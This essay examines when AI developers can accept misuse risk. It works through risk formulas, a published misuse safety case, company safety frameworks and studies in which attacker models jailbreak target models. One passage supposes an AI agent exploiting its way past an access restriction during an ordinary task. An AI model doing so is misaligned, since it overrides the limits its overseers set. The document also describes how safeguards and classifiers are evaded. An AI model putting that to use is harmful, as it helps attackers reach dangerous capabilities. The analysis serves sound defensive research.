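# Accepting AI risks as unlikely when a model can find the attack itself

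## What does it mean to accept a risk because an attack is unlikely?

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and add protections if they find any. They usually know these protections are imperfect. For example, a developer's chatbot might be able to help someone make a toxic gas. The developer trains it to refuse such requests, then hires a specialist to get round the refusals, who succeeds after four months. The developer releases the model anyway, because it believes that hardly anyone who wants to gas people also has four months to spare and a specialist's knowledge of language models.

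This is a risk acceptance, a decision to go ahead with a known risk left in place, for a stated reason. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (2010) applies the term even to an implicit decision to leave a risk alone. The dictionary of SNIA, the storage industry's association, is stricter. Its entry for *risk acceptance* follows the international vocabulary ISO Guide 73 in requiring an informed decision, and adds that somebody must keep monitoring and reviewing the risk afterwards. Safety engineers call the risk that remains after all the protections "residual risk". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a "risk owner" decides whether to live with this risk or spend more on reducing it. In the example, the developer is the risk owner, but the people who might breathe the gas are not its staff.

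The developer's reasoning holds as long as four months of a specialist's work is hard to get. If a capable AI model can do that work, the risk remains, but the developer may no longer have that reason to accept it.

### Safeguards and the ways past them

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses "safeguards" in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* to mean technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards for an imaginary developer. The developer trains the model to refuse, checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, pays for reports of weaknesses and retrains its systems every 24 hours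 on the weaknesses reported.

The same developer runs classifiers, which are separate AI filters that block requests or answers that look dangerous. An input classifier screens each request before the main model receives it. An output classifier then checks the request and the answer together, which catches some dangerous answers to requests that looked harmless on their own.

An exploit is a working way to get past a safeguard or abuse a flaw in software. A jailbreak is an exploit that gets past an AI model's safeguards by prompting the model in an unusual way. Some jailbreaks get an answer to only one question, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Clymer and colleagues use a strict definition of a universal jailbreak: a procedure that a computer can run, or a person can trivially follow, to turn any question into a prompt that gets the answer an unprotected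 model would have given. Someone who receives a universal jailbreak needs almost no skill to use it, even if finding it took great skill.

Obfuscation means disguising a request or an answer so that a filter does not recognise it. It works when the main model can interpret the disguised text but the classifier cannot, so a classifier adds little protection if it can interpret far less than the main model can.

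### Splitting likelihood into three factors

Risk is usually defined by how bad an event would be and how likely it is. The entry *risk* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists about two dozen official definitions, and most have these two parts. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives expected harm. For example, a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people amounts to one expected death a year.

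With an attacker in the picture, likelihood itself has parts. DHS splits it into the chance that somebody attacks and the chance that the attack succeeds once somebody has tried. Its worked example is a site with guards who fail to stop one attack in ten and equipment that fails three times in ten. An attempted attack therefore gets through 3 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.3). DHS then puts the chance of an attempt at 5 per cent, and the chance of a successful attack drops to 0.15 per cent. That one assumption made the site look twenty times safer, and it is the only number of the three that describes the outside world and not the site's own defences. (Some fields refuse the discount and plan as if the attack were certain.)

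For the misuse of an AI model it helps to split likelihood once more:

expected harm = N × p × q × H

Here N is the number of people who try in a year, p is the chance that each finds an exploit, q is the chance that the exploit then leads to harm, and H is the harm done each time. The factor q is needed because getting past a safeguard is rarely enough to cause harm. The would-be poisoner still has to buy materials, follow the instructions correctly and avoid arrest.

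Published risk models factor the same quantity slightly differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, so the chance of success combines p and q. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks.

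Anterola and colleagues also show how to calculate an attack's chance of success, p. If an attack has several stages that must all work, their probabilities multiply, with each conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. If the attacker can choose between routes and any one is enough, two independent routes with chances a and b give 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Two routes at 10 per cent each therefore give 19 per cent. A developer who has measured how hard one jailbreak is to find has only a lower bound on p, since there may be other jailbreaks.

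The factors also affect each other. DHS counts anything that reduces an adversary's confidence of success as a deterrent, which means that some people stay out of N only because they expect p to be low. If exploits become easier to find, more people will look for them. However, a higher p may come with a lower q, a link that Anterola and colleagues leave out of their model for simplicity. People who can break a safeguard unaided are probably more competent than average at the steps that follow, and a beginner who is handed the exploit may well fail at those steps. This supports the developer's case, but the support is much weaker if the jailbroken model also helps the beginner with the remaining steps.

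### Four grounds for accepting a risk

"Attackers would need rare skill" is a claim that p is small. Skill here means attacker sophistication, which consists of expertise, time, money and access. The specialist's four months are an evasion cost, the time or money an attacker must spend to get past the safeguards. The developer is betting that few attackers can or will spend that much.

"Attacks are rare" is a claim that N is small. It is usually based on the attack rate, or base rate of attack, which is the number of attacks of a given kind in a given period. In one of the wordings collected by NIST, likelihood depends both on how easy the exploit is and on how often attackers go after the target "at present". But NIST's *likelihood of occurrence* measures only capability. It is the probability that a given threat can exploit a given weakness, regardless of how many threats there are.

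The claim that few people attempt an attack is easy to confuse with the claim that few people have the skill to carry it out, but the two need different evidence. A developer can test how hard a safeguard is to beat, but finding out how many people are trying requires monitoring real-world activity. A record of only successful attacks can't distinguish the two, because it will be short whether nobody tries or thousands try and fail. If thousands are failing, successful attacks are rare because they require rare skill, so anything that supplies that skill undermines both the claim that attacks are rare and the claim that they are hard.

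Developers and regulators also accept risks on the ground that a model gives an attacker negligible uplift, meaning that using it barely increases the attacker's chance of causing harm. Anterola and colleagues compute the expected harm with the AI system and subtract the expected harm without it. If the dangerous material is already in any library, the difference is close to zero however easy the jailbreak. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, has a rule of this type. Signatories need not carry out the chapter's measures against theft and unauthorised access for a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

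The remaining reason to accept a risk is that the possible harm, H, is small. DHS illustrates risk acceptance with such a case, in which an organisation finds that protection would cost more than the damage. British safety regulation has a related rule, the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"). As Feakins and colleagues describe it, a risk owner may stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement, so the decision depends on the effort protection requires as well as the size of the harm.

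A model that is good at finding exploits barely weakens these last two arguments. If the information a jailbreak releases is harmless or freely available, that remains true whoever or whatever finds the jailbreak. The model is a problem only for risks that were accepted because attacks are rare or require rare skill.

Under the EU code, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm and explain why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people circumventing the safeguards and for models improving after the assessment. They also write down the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would stop holding. If a developer accepts a risk because skilled attackers are rare, the first condition on that list should be the arrival of a model with the attackers' skill. Developers still choose how much risk to accept, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown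 University, notes, but they have to set the criteria in advance and cannot loosen them when a release is due.

### Red teams and safety cases

A developer estimates p by using a red team, people or models asked to break the safeguards so that the developer learns of weaknesses before attackers do. The four-month specialist was a red team of one. Real attackers may be more numerous and more patient than any hired team, so Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the team compensating advantages, such as weaker filters or full knowledge of the safeguards. A red team's failure to find an attack is informative only to the extent that the team could have found one. AISI therefore wants a positive argument that the team was capable and had good reason to try hard. "Capable" may not mean "expert" once the likely attacker is a beginner with a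 strong model.

The red team's results then go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The format comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case is valid. One of its sample objectives is a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A developer can support such a low probability by arguing that the model is incapable of the harm, or that safeguards hold back people who would use it to cause the harm. A misuse safety case that relies on safeguards depends partly on assumptions about the attackers. Those assumptions apply only to a particular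 year, because who can break a safeguard depends on the tools people have at the time.

### Three roles for the model

A model can make the developer's estimate too low by giving an unskilled attacker the expertise to find an exploit. This raises p for each person who has such help. It also tends to raise N, because people who had given up on the idea of attacking now have a chance. Murray and colleagues call the better chance of success "efficacy uplift" and the larger number of attacks "volume uplift".

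A model can also find an exploit that then spreads to everyone. Somebody, perhaps a researcher with no bad intentions, runs the search once, and the result turns up on a forum. This changes p in a different way, because attackers no longer succeed or fail independently. Suppose 1,000 people each have a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a jailbreak. If nobody shares it, on average one person will have it. But there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one person finds it, and if the finder publishes, all 1,000 have it. The risk then depends on whether anyone, human or machine, finds the exploit, and on how quickly the developer closes the gap afterwards.

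The model may also use an exploit itself while pursuing a task. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step work with software tools, might run into an access restriction during an ordinary job and look for a way through it, even though nobody intended an attack. N then becomes the number of tasks in which the agent meets an obstacle, which doesn't depend on how many people are malicious. Anterola and colleagues define misuse as an AI system assisting a human actor in causing harm, which excludes this case. Murray and colleagues, who also study misuse, start their calculation with the number of threat actors, so the product is zero if there are none, whatever the agent does.

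Invented figures make the differences easier to see. In each row the last column is the product of the three before it.

| Situation | Attempts per year (N) | Chance of an exploit (p) | Chance it leads to harm (q) | Harmful events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people search unaided | 1,000 people | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| A model helps each person search | 1,000 people | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 | 2 |
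| A published exploit stays open all year | 1,000 people | about 1 | 1 in 10 | about 100 |
| An agent uses exploits during its own tasks | 10 million tasks | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 |

A developer who accepted the risk based on the top row, one harmful event in ten years, could be underestimating the rate by a factor of ten to a thousand, even if the number of people who want to do harm stays the same. The factor of a thousand assumes that nobody repairs the safeguard for a year. If the developer repairs it within a day, the published exploit adds about a quarter of one event, assuming attempts are spread evenly over the year rather than concentrated on the day the exploit appears.

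## Where do AI safety cases depend on attackers being few and unskilled?

A developer who wants estimates instead of such invented figures can use the method in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Their imaginary developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, would give real help to people trying to cause large-scale harm, so the developer can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It argues instead that the safeguards make attackers spend so much extra time that the expected harm per year stays below a threshold, T.

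### From red-teaming hours to yearly harm

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of one route to harm. Red-teamers then try to get the protected assistant to answer them, in any order and any wording, while the developer records how long they spend. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent.

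The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. The developer tells them when a real user would have lost the account, but lets them carry on and adds time to their score. Another red team determines how much time to add by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. The developer then merges all the curves and extends the trend to get E(r), the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.

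The remaining inputs describe novices. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Experts estimate p(t), the chance that a novice who invests a total time t will succeed. They also estimate f(t), which describes how the time people will invest varies from one novice to the next. Perhaps most give up after a month and a few persist for a year. The expected harm per year is then

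R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each successful attempt. The integral over all times from zero upwards gives the average chance of success across patient and impatient novices. a and D correspond to N and H in the formula N × p × q × H, and the integral replaces p × q.

The developer needs R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. For the world without it, experts estimate the success curve p_none(t) directly. They also estimate p_pre(t), the curve for an assistant with no safeguards, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The developer then derives the curve for the protected assistant, p_post, from the red-teaming results:

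p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day when nothing blocks them. Getting r answers takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, and the equation assumes that a novice who has r answers has got equally far either way. Suppose a novice makes one request a day, and evading the safeguards for 30 requests costs 60 extra days. The chance of success after 90 days with the protected assistant then equals the chance after 30 days with the unprotected one. (Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as random, since some people find a jailbreak sooner than others, but a fixed value is enough to see how the model works.)

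The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant, and the developer releases the assistant only if the uplift is below T. The paper's formula for R with no assistant appears to contain p_pre, but by the paper's definitions it should contain p_none. With p_pre, the uplift could never be above zero, however weak the safeguards, because safeguards can't make an assistant more useful to an attacker than it was without them.

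In this risk model, safeguards only delay attackers. Refusals, classifiers and identity checks each add days to a novice's project, which reduces the risk because some novices give up before finishing. If a capable AI model can evade the safeguards for the novice, most of that delay disappears.

### The claims about attackers

The developer arranges its evidence under numbered claims. The top claim, C0, is that the risk stays below T. It depends on three other claims. C1 is that only one route to harm matters, C2 is that the safeguards and the developer's responses keep the risk from that route below T, and C3 is that the safeguards stay in place.

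In the paper's outline, C1 is the claim that the assistant can pose risks of the relevant kind only by helping novices along the chosen route. The fuller version omits the word "novice", but the rest of the calculation still depends on attackers being novices, since a, f(t) and the two-week minimum all describe them. If a trained chemist or a criminal group also benefits from the assistant, the harm they do is missing from R. The support listed for C1 is experts' assessment of capability tests. Such tests can show whether the assistant helps skilled people, but not how many skilled people want to do harm.

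C1 can stay true even if attackers use AI. A novice with a strong model still has no experience and less than $30,000, but may be able to do more than "novice" suggests.

Claim C2.2.1.4 is that individual red-teamers are on average more competent than individual novices, have comparable resources and are well motivated. To support this, the developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them large sums for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The argument is that if these contractors need nine days per request, novices will need at least nine, so the measured E(r) errs on the safe side. But if novices have a model that searches for attacks better than the contractors do, E(r) errs on the unsafe side.

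The comparison is even weaker because "novice" is defined by experience in the field relevant to the harm, so someone who knows nothing about pathogens but is very good at jailbreaking chatbots can still count as a novice.

Comparing individuals also leaves out how many of them there are. Suppose each of 20 red-teamers has a 1 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a month. The whole team then has an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing. If 10,000 ordinary users are each one-twentieth as likely to find it, there is over a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Clymer and colleagues recognise that far more people will search after release and share what they find, so they keep the red team working throughout the deployment and let it look for jailbreaks on the internet and on black markets. But a single novice with an AI attacker can start a thousand searches, so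 even a few attackers can do as much searching as a large crowd.

The uplift model also assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that attempts are independent of each other. Its creators admit that some of their assumptions are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative, for instance by choosing a high value for a. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the same safety case, states that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will grow during deployment, which is a reason to choose conservative assumptions.

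The example also depends on a less obvious assumption about how fast a novice can use the answers. Experts judge that nobody benefits from more than three a day. Because of the daily retraining, a jailbreak detected on its first day of use would then yield about three useful answers. But a novice whose model has prepared all the questions in advance could collect a hundred answers that day and work through them later.

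C3 also relies partly on the judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. The example includes no red-team measurement to support this judgement, so it depends heavily on people with the necessary skill being rare.

### What cheap evasion does to the estimate

In a hypothetical example, ten novices a year each spend 100 days on an attempt, and each success kills 1,000 people. Each request takes one day, and evading the safeguards adds nine more, so each novice gets ten answers. If a model takes over the search for jailbreaks and evasion adds only 0.1 day per request, each novice gets 91 answers in the same 100 days.

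How much the risk rises depends on how the chance of success grows with time. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant has a 10 per cent chance of success after 100 days.

| How the chance of success grows | Chance per attempt at 9 extra days | Chance per attempt at 0.1 extra day | Expected deaths per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to time | 1% | 9.1% | 100, then 909 | about 9-fold |
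| With the cube of time | 0.01% | 7.5% | 1, then 751 | about 750-fold |

The increase is a factor of 10/1.1, or about 9.1, in the top row and the cube of that in the bottom row. It doesn't depend on how patient the novices are, as long as the chances of success stay well below 100 per cent. Even a developer who knew f(t) perfectly would be wrong by the same factor.

A cubic curve is plausible for a route with three stages that must all work, because if the chance of completing each stage grows in proportion to the time spent, the chance of completing all three grows with the cube of that time. It also makes the safeguards look best at the start, with one expected death a year instead of a hundred. A developer is therefore most likely to accept the risk in the case where easy evasion increases it most.

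The risk in the example would be higher if the novices made more than ten attempts or got extra help with the steps after the jailbreak. But the example may also overstate the risk, because it assumes that the model gets past the safeguards reliably and for every kind of request, which only red-teaming experiments can establish.

Another problem is that E(r) is measured in the attacker's own time, but a model can search for an attack while its user sleeps. The novice's main cost is then money for computing, and a novice in this safety case may have almost $30,000. To measure evasion cost for such an attacker, the developer would have to record the red team's whole search budget, including money and computing as well as hours.

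### A hundred attempts that share one exploit

Independence between attempts matters in a different way. If attackers make 100 attempts in a year and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the expected number of successes is one. The expected number is also one if there is a 1 per cent chance that a universal jailbreak exists and reaches everybody, but then either all 100 attempts succeed or none do.

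| Successes in the year | Independent attempts | One shared exploit |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 63% | 1% |
| At least ten | about 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| All 100 | practically zero | 1% |

When a single success is enough to cause a catastrophe, as with an engineered pandemic, sharing an exploit lowers the chance of disaster from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. But sharing makes disaster far more likely when it takes many simultaneous attacks to overwhelm hospitals or emergency services. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective of keeping the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. If each success kills 100 people and all of a year's attacks count as one event, the independent attempts narrowly meet this objective, while the shared exploit misses it by a factor of 100,000.

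Clymer and colleagues set their threshold on expected harm, and R is the same in both cases. Their formula gives the right average even when attempts are linked, provided D is the same for every success. A developer can therefore meet the threshold while facing a 1 per cent yearly chance of a hundred successful attacks at once.

People who search for exploits by hand tend to find different ones at different times, although they may share them afterwards. Two strangers who use the same model to attack the same safeguard may well find the same exploit independently. Attacks that use AI could therefore be correlated even if nobody publishes what they find.

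### When the three-month buffer disappears

Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times. The jailbreak appears on a chosen day, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress. With the example's settings, the risk takes three months to rise above T, averaged over many runs.

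The developer allows itself one month to strengthen the safeguards or, if that fails, to restrict access to the assistant, so it would act in time. Both numbers are illustrative, and the paper calls the month arbitrary.

The buffer exists because novices need months to finish the project, even with every question answered. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month response would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let a user cause large-scale harm within a few days, and they leave such fast attacks as an open problem. Some cyberattacks could be this fast, and attacks that are slow today could become fast if the jailbroken model takes over more of the work.

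The buffer can also run out before the developer knows about the jailbreak. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer only promises to act within a month of identifying the risk, which leaves two months to notice it. The developer may notice a jailbreak on a public forum within days. A jailbreak that a model has found for a single user is harder to notice, and the classifiers won't log it if it evades them.

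Another assumption is that the jailbreak does not change the number or timing of attempts. If news of the jailbreak attracts people who had not planned an attempt, the risk reaches T sooner.

In the simulation, the safeguards also fail only once. Suppose instead that attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, and each stays open for a month before the developer closes it. If attackers then need eleven months to find another, the assistant is exposed for a twelfth of the time. If a model finds the next one within a week, the assistant is exposed for about four-fifths of the time. Repairing the safeguards then achieves little, which leaves the developer with its last resort of restricting access.

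### Can the method be repaired from within?

The method can accommodate much of this criticism. Clymer and colleagues let their red-teamers use anything a novice could use, explicitly including other AI models. If the red-teamers work with the strongest model that attackers can get, E(r) already accounts for the AI attacker. In the worked example, the developer would measure 0.1 day per request before release instead of the reassuring nine days.

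The developer can also raise a, and rerun the simulation with faster novices and exploits that can each be reused in many attempts. Because the red team keeps working after release, it can include a new model in its measurements soon after the model becomes available.

This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't justify a safety case whose main evidence about the red team is the contractors' credentials. Allowing contractors to use an AI model doesn't show that they used it well. Those who built their reputations on handmade jailbreaks may prefer to keep making them by hand. The developer would then have measured how long experts take, and learned little about what novices can do with a good model.

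The red team is also limited to the models that exist during the test. The safety case therefore forecasts risk just one month ahead and repeats the evaluation. That is reasonable if attackers' tools improve gradually, but a major release could change E(r) suddenly. A leading developer has an advantage here because it can give its red team an unreleased model without safeguards before outsiders have anything as good.

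### When the argument is that the model can't do it

A developer can make the simpler argument that a weaker model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops this "inability" argument for cyberattacks.

They rank attackers in seven tiers. The lowest is a person with no technical skill, such as a disgruntled worker. The second is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst who knows little about security, and the third is an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Attackers in these three tiers have up to $1,000 and several weeks for an operation. The highest is a well-resourced state, which may spend between $10 million and $1 billion over years.

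A model provides uplift if it makes an attacker as effective as someone in a higher tier. The developer looks for the "easiest" ways to cause serious harm, which require the least sophisticated capabilities, and tests the model on them. The main tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. If the model can't make a technical non-expert as effective as an apprentice on the easiest tasks, the developer concludes that it is unlikely to be dangerous on harder ones.

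This argument depends on attackers having limited skill, but hardly on there being few of them. Goemans and colleagues don't use an estimate of how many attackers there are, and they leave the possibility of larger or more frequent attacks to later research.

One place where safety cases depend on attackers being unskilled is elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model through better prompts, tools or extra training. Goemans and colleagues allow testers to make only a limited effort when the attacker is unsophisticated, because such a person would not build an elaborate set-up either. But if another model can build the set-up, the attacker gets results that the testers never tried to get. The rule therefore allows the lightest testing for the least skilled attackers, even though they have the most to gain from an AI model's help.

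The tiers have a similar weakness because they sort people mainly by training and experience, even though people in the lowest tiers also have access to commercial AI models. As those models improve, a data analyst and a security professional may achieve similar results, and the tier would then no longer show what an attacker can do.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called the capabilities of AI systems that act on their own speculative and left such systems for later work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No developer could use the inability argument for such a model.

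The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because doubts about the tests and the threshold itself then matter more. The institute's staff also expect arguments based on safeguards to keep needing some claims of inability. For example, in their misuse safety case, Clymer and colleagues rule out certain kinds of unexpected behaviour partly by claiming that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously.

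### Which attackers company frameworks cover

Companies' safety frameworks also have to specify an attacker, even when they don't calculate anything like R. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) sets out different attackers for different capabilities. For known chemical and biological weapons, the concern is individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it is a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs from leading programmes, and uses the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Once AI can automate top-level research, the policy's recommendations extend to users backed by the most capable states and to company insiders, including the chief executive.

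These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. It expects to meet the recommendation on known weapons but gives no guarantee against "continually adaptive attackers".

A company can also decide to change its definition of the attacker. Anthropic narrowed the security standard then in force in May 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders.

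OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help with known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention.

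The cybersecurity thresholds in the same framework don't specify who the attacker is. For example, a model reaches the High threshold if it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

| Source and threat | Attacker | Money and time |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, misuse of an assistant | Novice in the field of the harm | Under $30,000, over two weeks |
| Goemans and colleagues, cyberattacks, lowest tiers | Person with little or no security knowledge | Up to $1,000, several weeks |
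| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background | No figure in the threshold |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Millions of dollars |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | No figure in the threshold |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, both levels | None | None |

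Most of these definitions describe the attacker's skill at producing the harm, which is separate from skill at getting past safeguards. An AI attacker can give a biology graduate the second skill without improving their biology, so a developer can choose the right person from the table and still overestimate how long the safeguards will delay them.

A threshold that doesn't mention an attacker, like OpenAI's for cybersecurity, avoids this mistake when the company decides whether a model needs safeguards. The company must still decide how strong the safeguards should be, and that decision can again depend on how skilled it thinks attackers are.

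Anthropic has a goal that comes closer to addressing this problem. As part of its plans for AI that can automate research, it wants its internal red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. In the example of 20 red-teamers and 10,000 users, this would mean comparing the team with the users as a group instead of with the average user. However, bounty participants are only a sample of potential attackers, and they may not have the best models.

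OpenAI's definitions may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said the company was working on a framework to codify its practices for training runs.

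Google DeepMind has proposed safety cases for future systems as part of its frontier safety framework, as the AI Security Institute notes. The advantages it recommends giving red-teamers are one way to make up for attackers who are better than the testers, but someone still has to decide how much better the attackers might be.

The safety margin in the EU code of practice allows for this uncertainty, and it should be wide enough to cover a novice with next year's model. In the worked example, a tenfold margin would be enough if success grows in proportion to time, but far too small if it grows with the cube of time. A developer can't tell how wide a margin it needs without estimating how success grows with time.

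## Can AI models find new ways past safeguards without an expert?

To choose a safety margin, a developer needs to know how well novices' models can find attacks. Researchers measure this by giving an attacker model a list of harmful requests that the target model should refuse, limiting the number of tries, and having a judge (usually a third model) decide which of the target's answers are harmful. The result is a success rate, but each study calculates it differently, so a rate of 97 per cent in one study can't be compared directly with 8 per cent in another.

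### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attacker models with 29 target models. They first trained the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples so they would stop refusing to take part. Each attacker then worked through 50 requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with up to 25 tries per request, using four published methods in which a model writes the prompts. The methods' designers had supplied instructions and examples, but nobody helped during the attacks. A request counted as a success for the attacker if any try worked, and each pair's score came from its best method.

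The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for models. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a single target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the two scores:

ln(S/(1 − S)) = k × [ln(A/(1 − A)) − ln(T/(1 − T))] + b

S is the success rate, and A and T are the attacker's and target's exam scores as fractions. The logarithms stretch both ends of the scale, so improving from 90 to 95 per cent counts about as much as improving from 50 to 68. k sets how steep the curve is, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target have equal scores. The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

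With these values, a target that scores 62 per cent on the exam and never changes would fare as follows.

| Attacker's exam score | Predicted share of requests broken |
|---|---|
| 40% | 9% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% |

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62 per cent, so the last two rows extend the curve to attackers that the researchers didn't have. If the curve holds, a developer who measured 9 per cent at release and didn't change the safeguard could face 90 per cent after other companies release stronger models. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

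The curve shows attack success falling sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker, which is encouraging for a developer's next model. The researchers also expect human red-teamers to become less effective as models overtake them. But if a human red team then fails to break a model, that is little evidence that the model would withstand an attacker as capable as itself.

Four early Llama models, from Meta, resisted attacks much better than the curve predicts, even when the attacker was far more capable than they were. This is probably because of heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. A developer can therefore delay the point at which stronger attackers succeed, although later Llama models resisted attacks only about as well as the curve predicts.

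The exam score is also only a rough measure of attacking ability. Scores in social-science subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering. This correlation may not be causal, but it suggests that a developer who tests a new model only for knowledge of biology or hacking could miss a good attacker.

### Attacks with ready-made instructions

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used a simpler set-up in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They gave written instructions to four attacker models, all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each attacker then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, without supervision. Three judge models scored the targets' answers from 0 to 5. Only a 5, which meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

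Overall, 68 of the 70 requests (97 per cent) got a top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The success rates for single targets, still counting the best of four attackers, ranged from 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 to 3 per cent (two requests) for Claude 4 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 61 per cent. The overall rate shows that a determined person could probably get an answer from some model, but a developer deciding whether to release its model needs that model's rate.

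The attackers differed just as widely. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90 per cent of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13 per cent, because it often revealed its strategy or began preventing the jailbreak instead of attempting it. DeepSeek-V3, a model without extended reasoning, got a top score for only four of 900 answers when given the same instructions.

An expert was still involved, because Hagendorff and colleagues wrote the attackers' instructions and refined them through extensive pretesting. The instructions suggested persuasive strategies and explained what to do after a refusal. When the researchers gave only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear able to succeed. Even with full instructions, the attackers mostly used the suggested strategies and showed "little additional creativity". However, the expert had to write the instructions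 only once, and anyone who obtains them can use them without the expert's skill, much as a novice can use somebody else's universal jailbreak. (The researchers did not publish them.)

Newer targets are harder to break. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were fairly small open models that no longer refused anything, and no human expert took part. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the answer was harmful.

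| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over many prompts, guided by the answers | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.8%) |
| Repeated revision of a prompt | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.6%) |
| Fixed disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |

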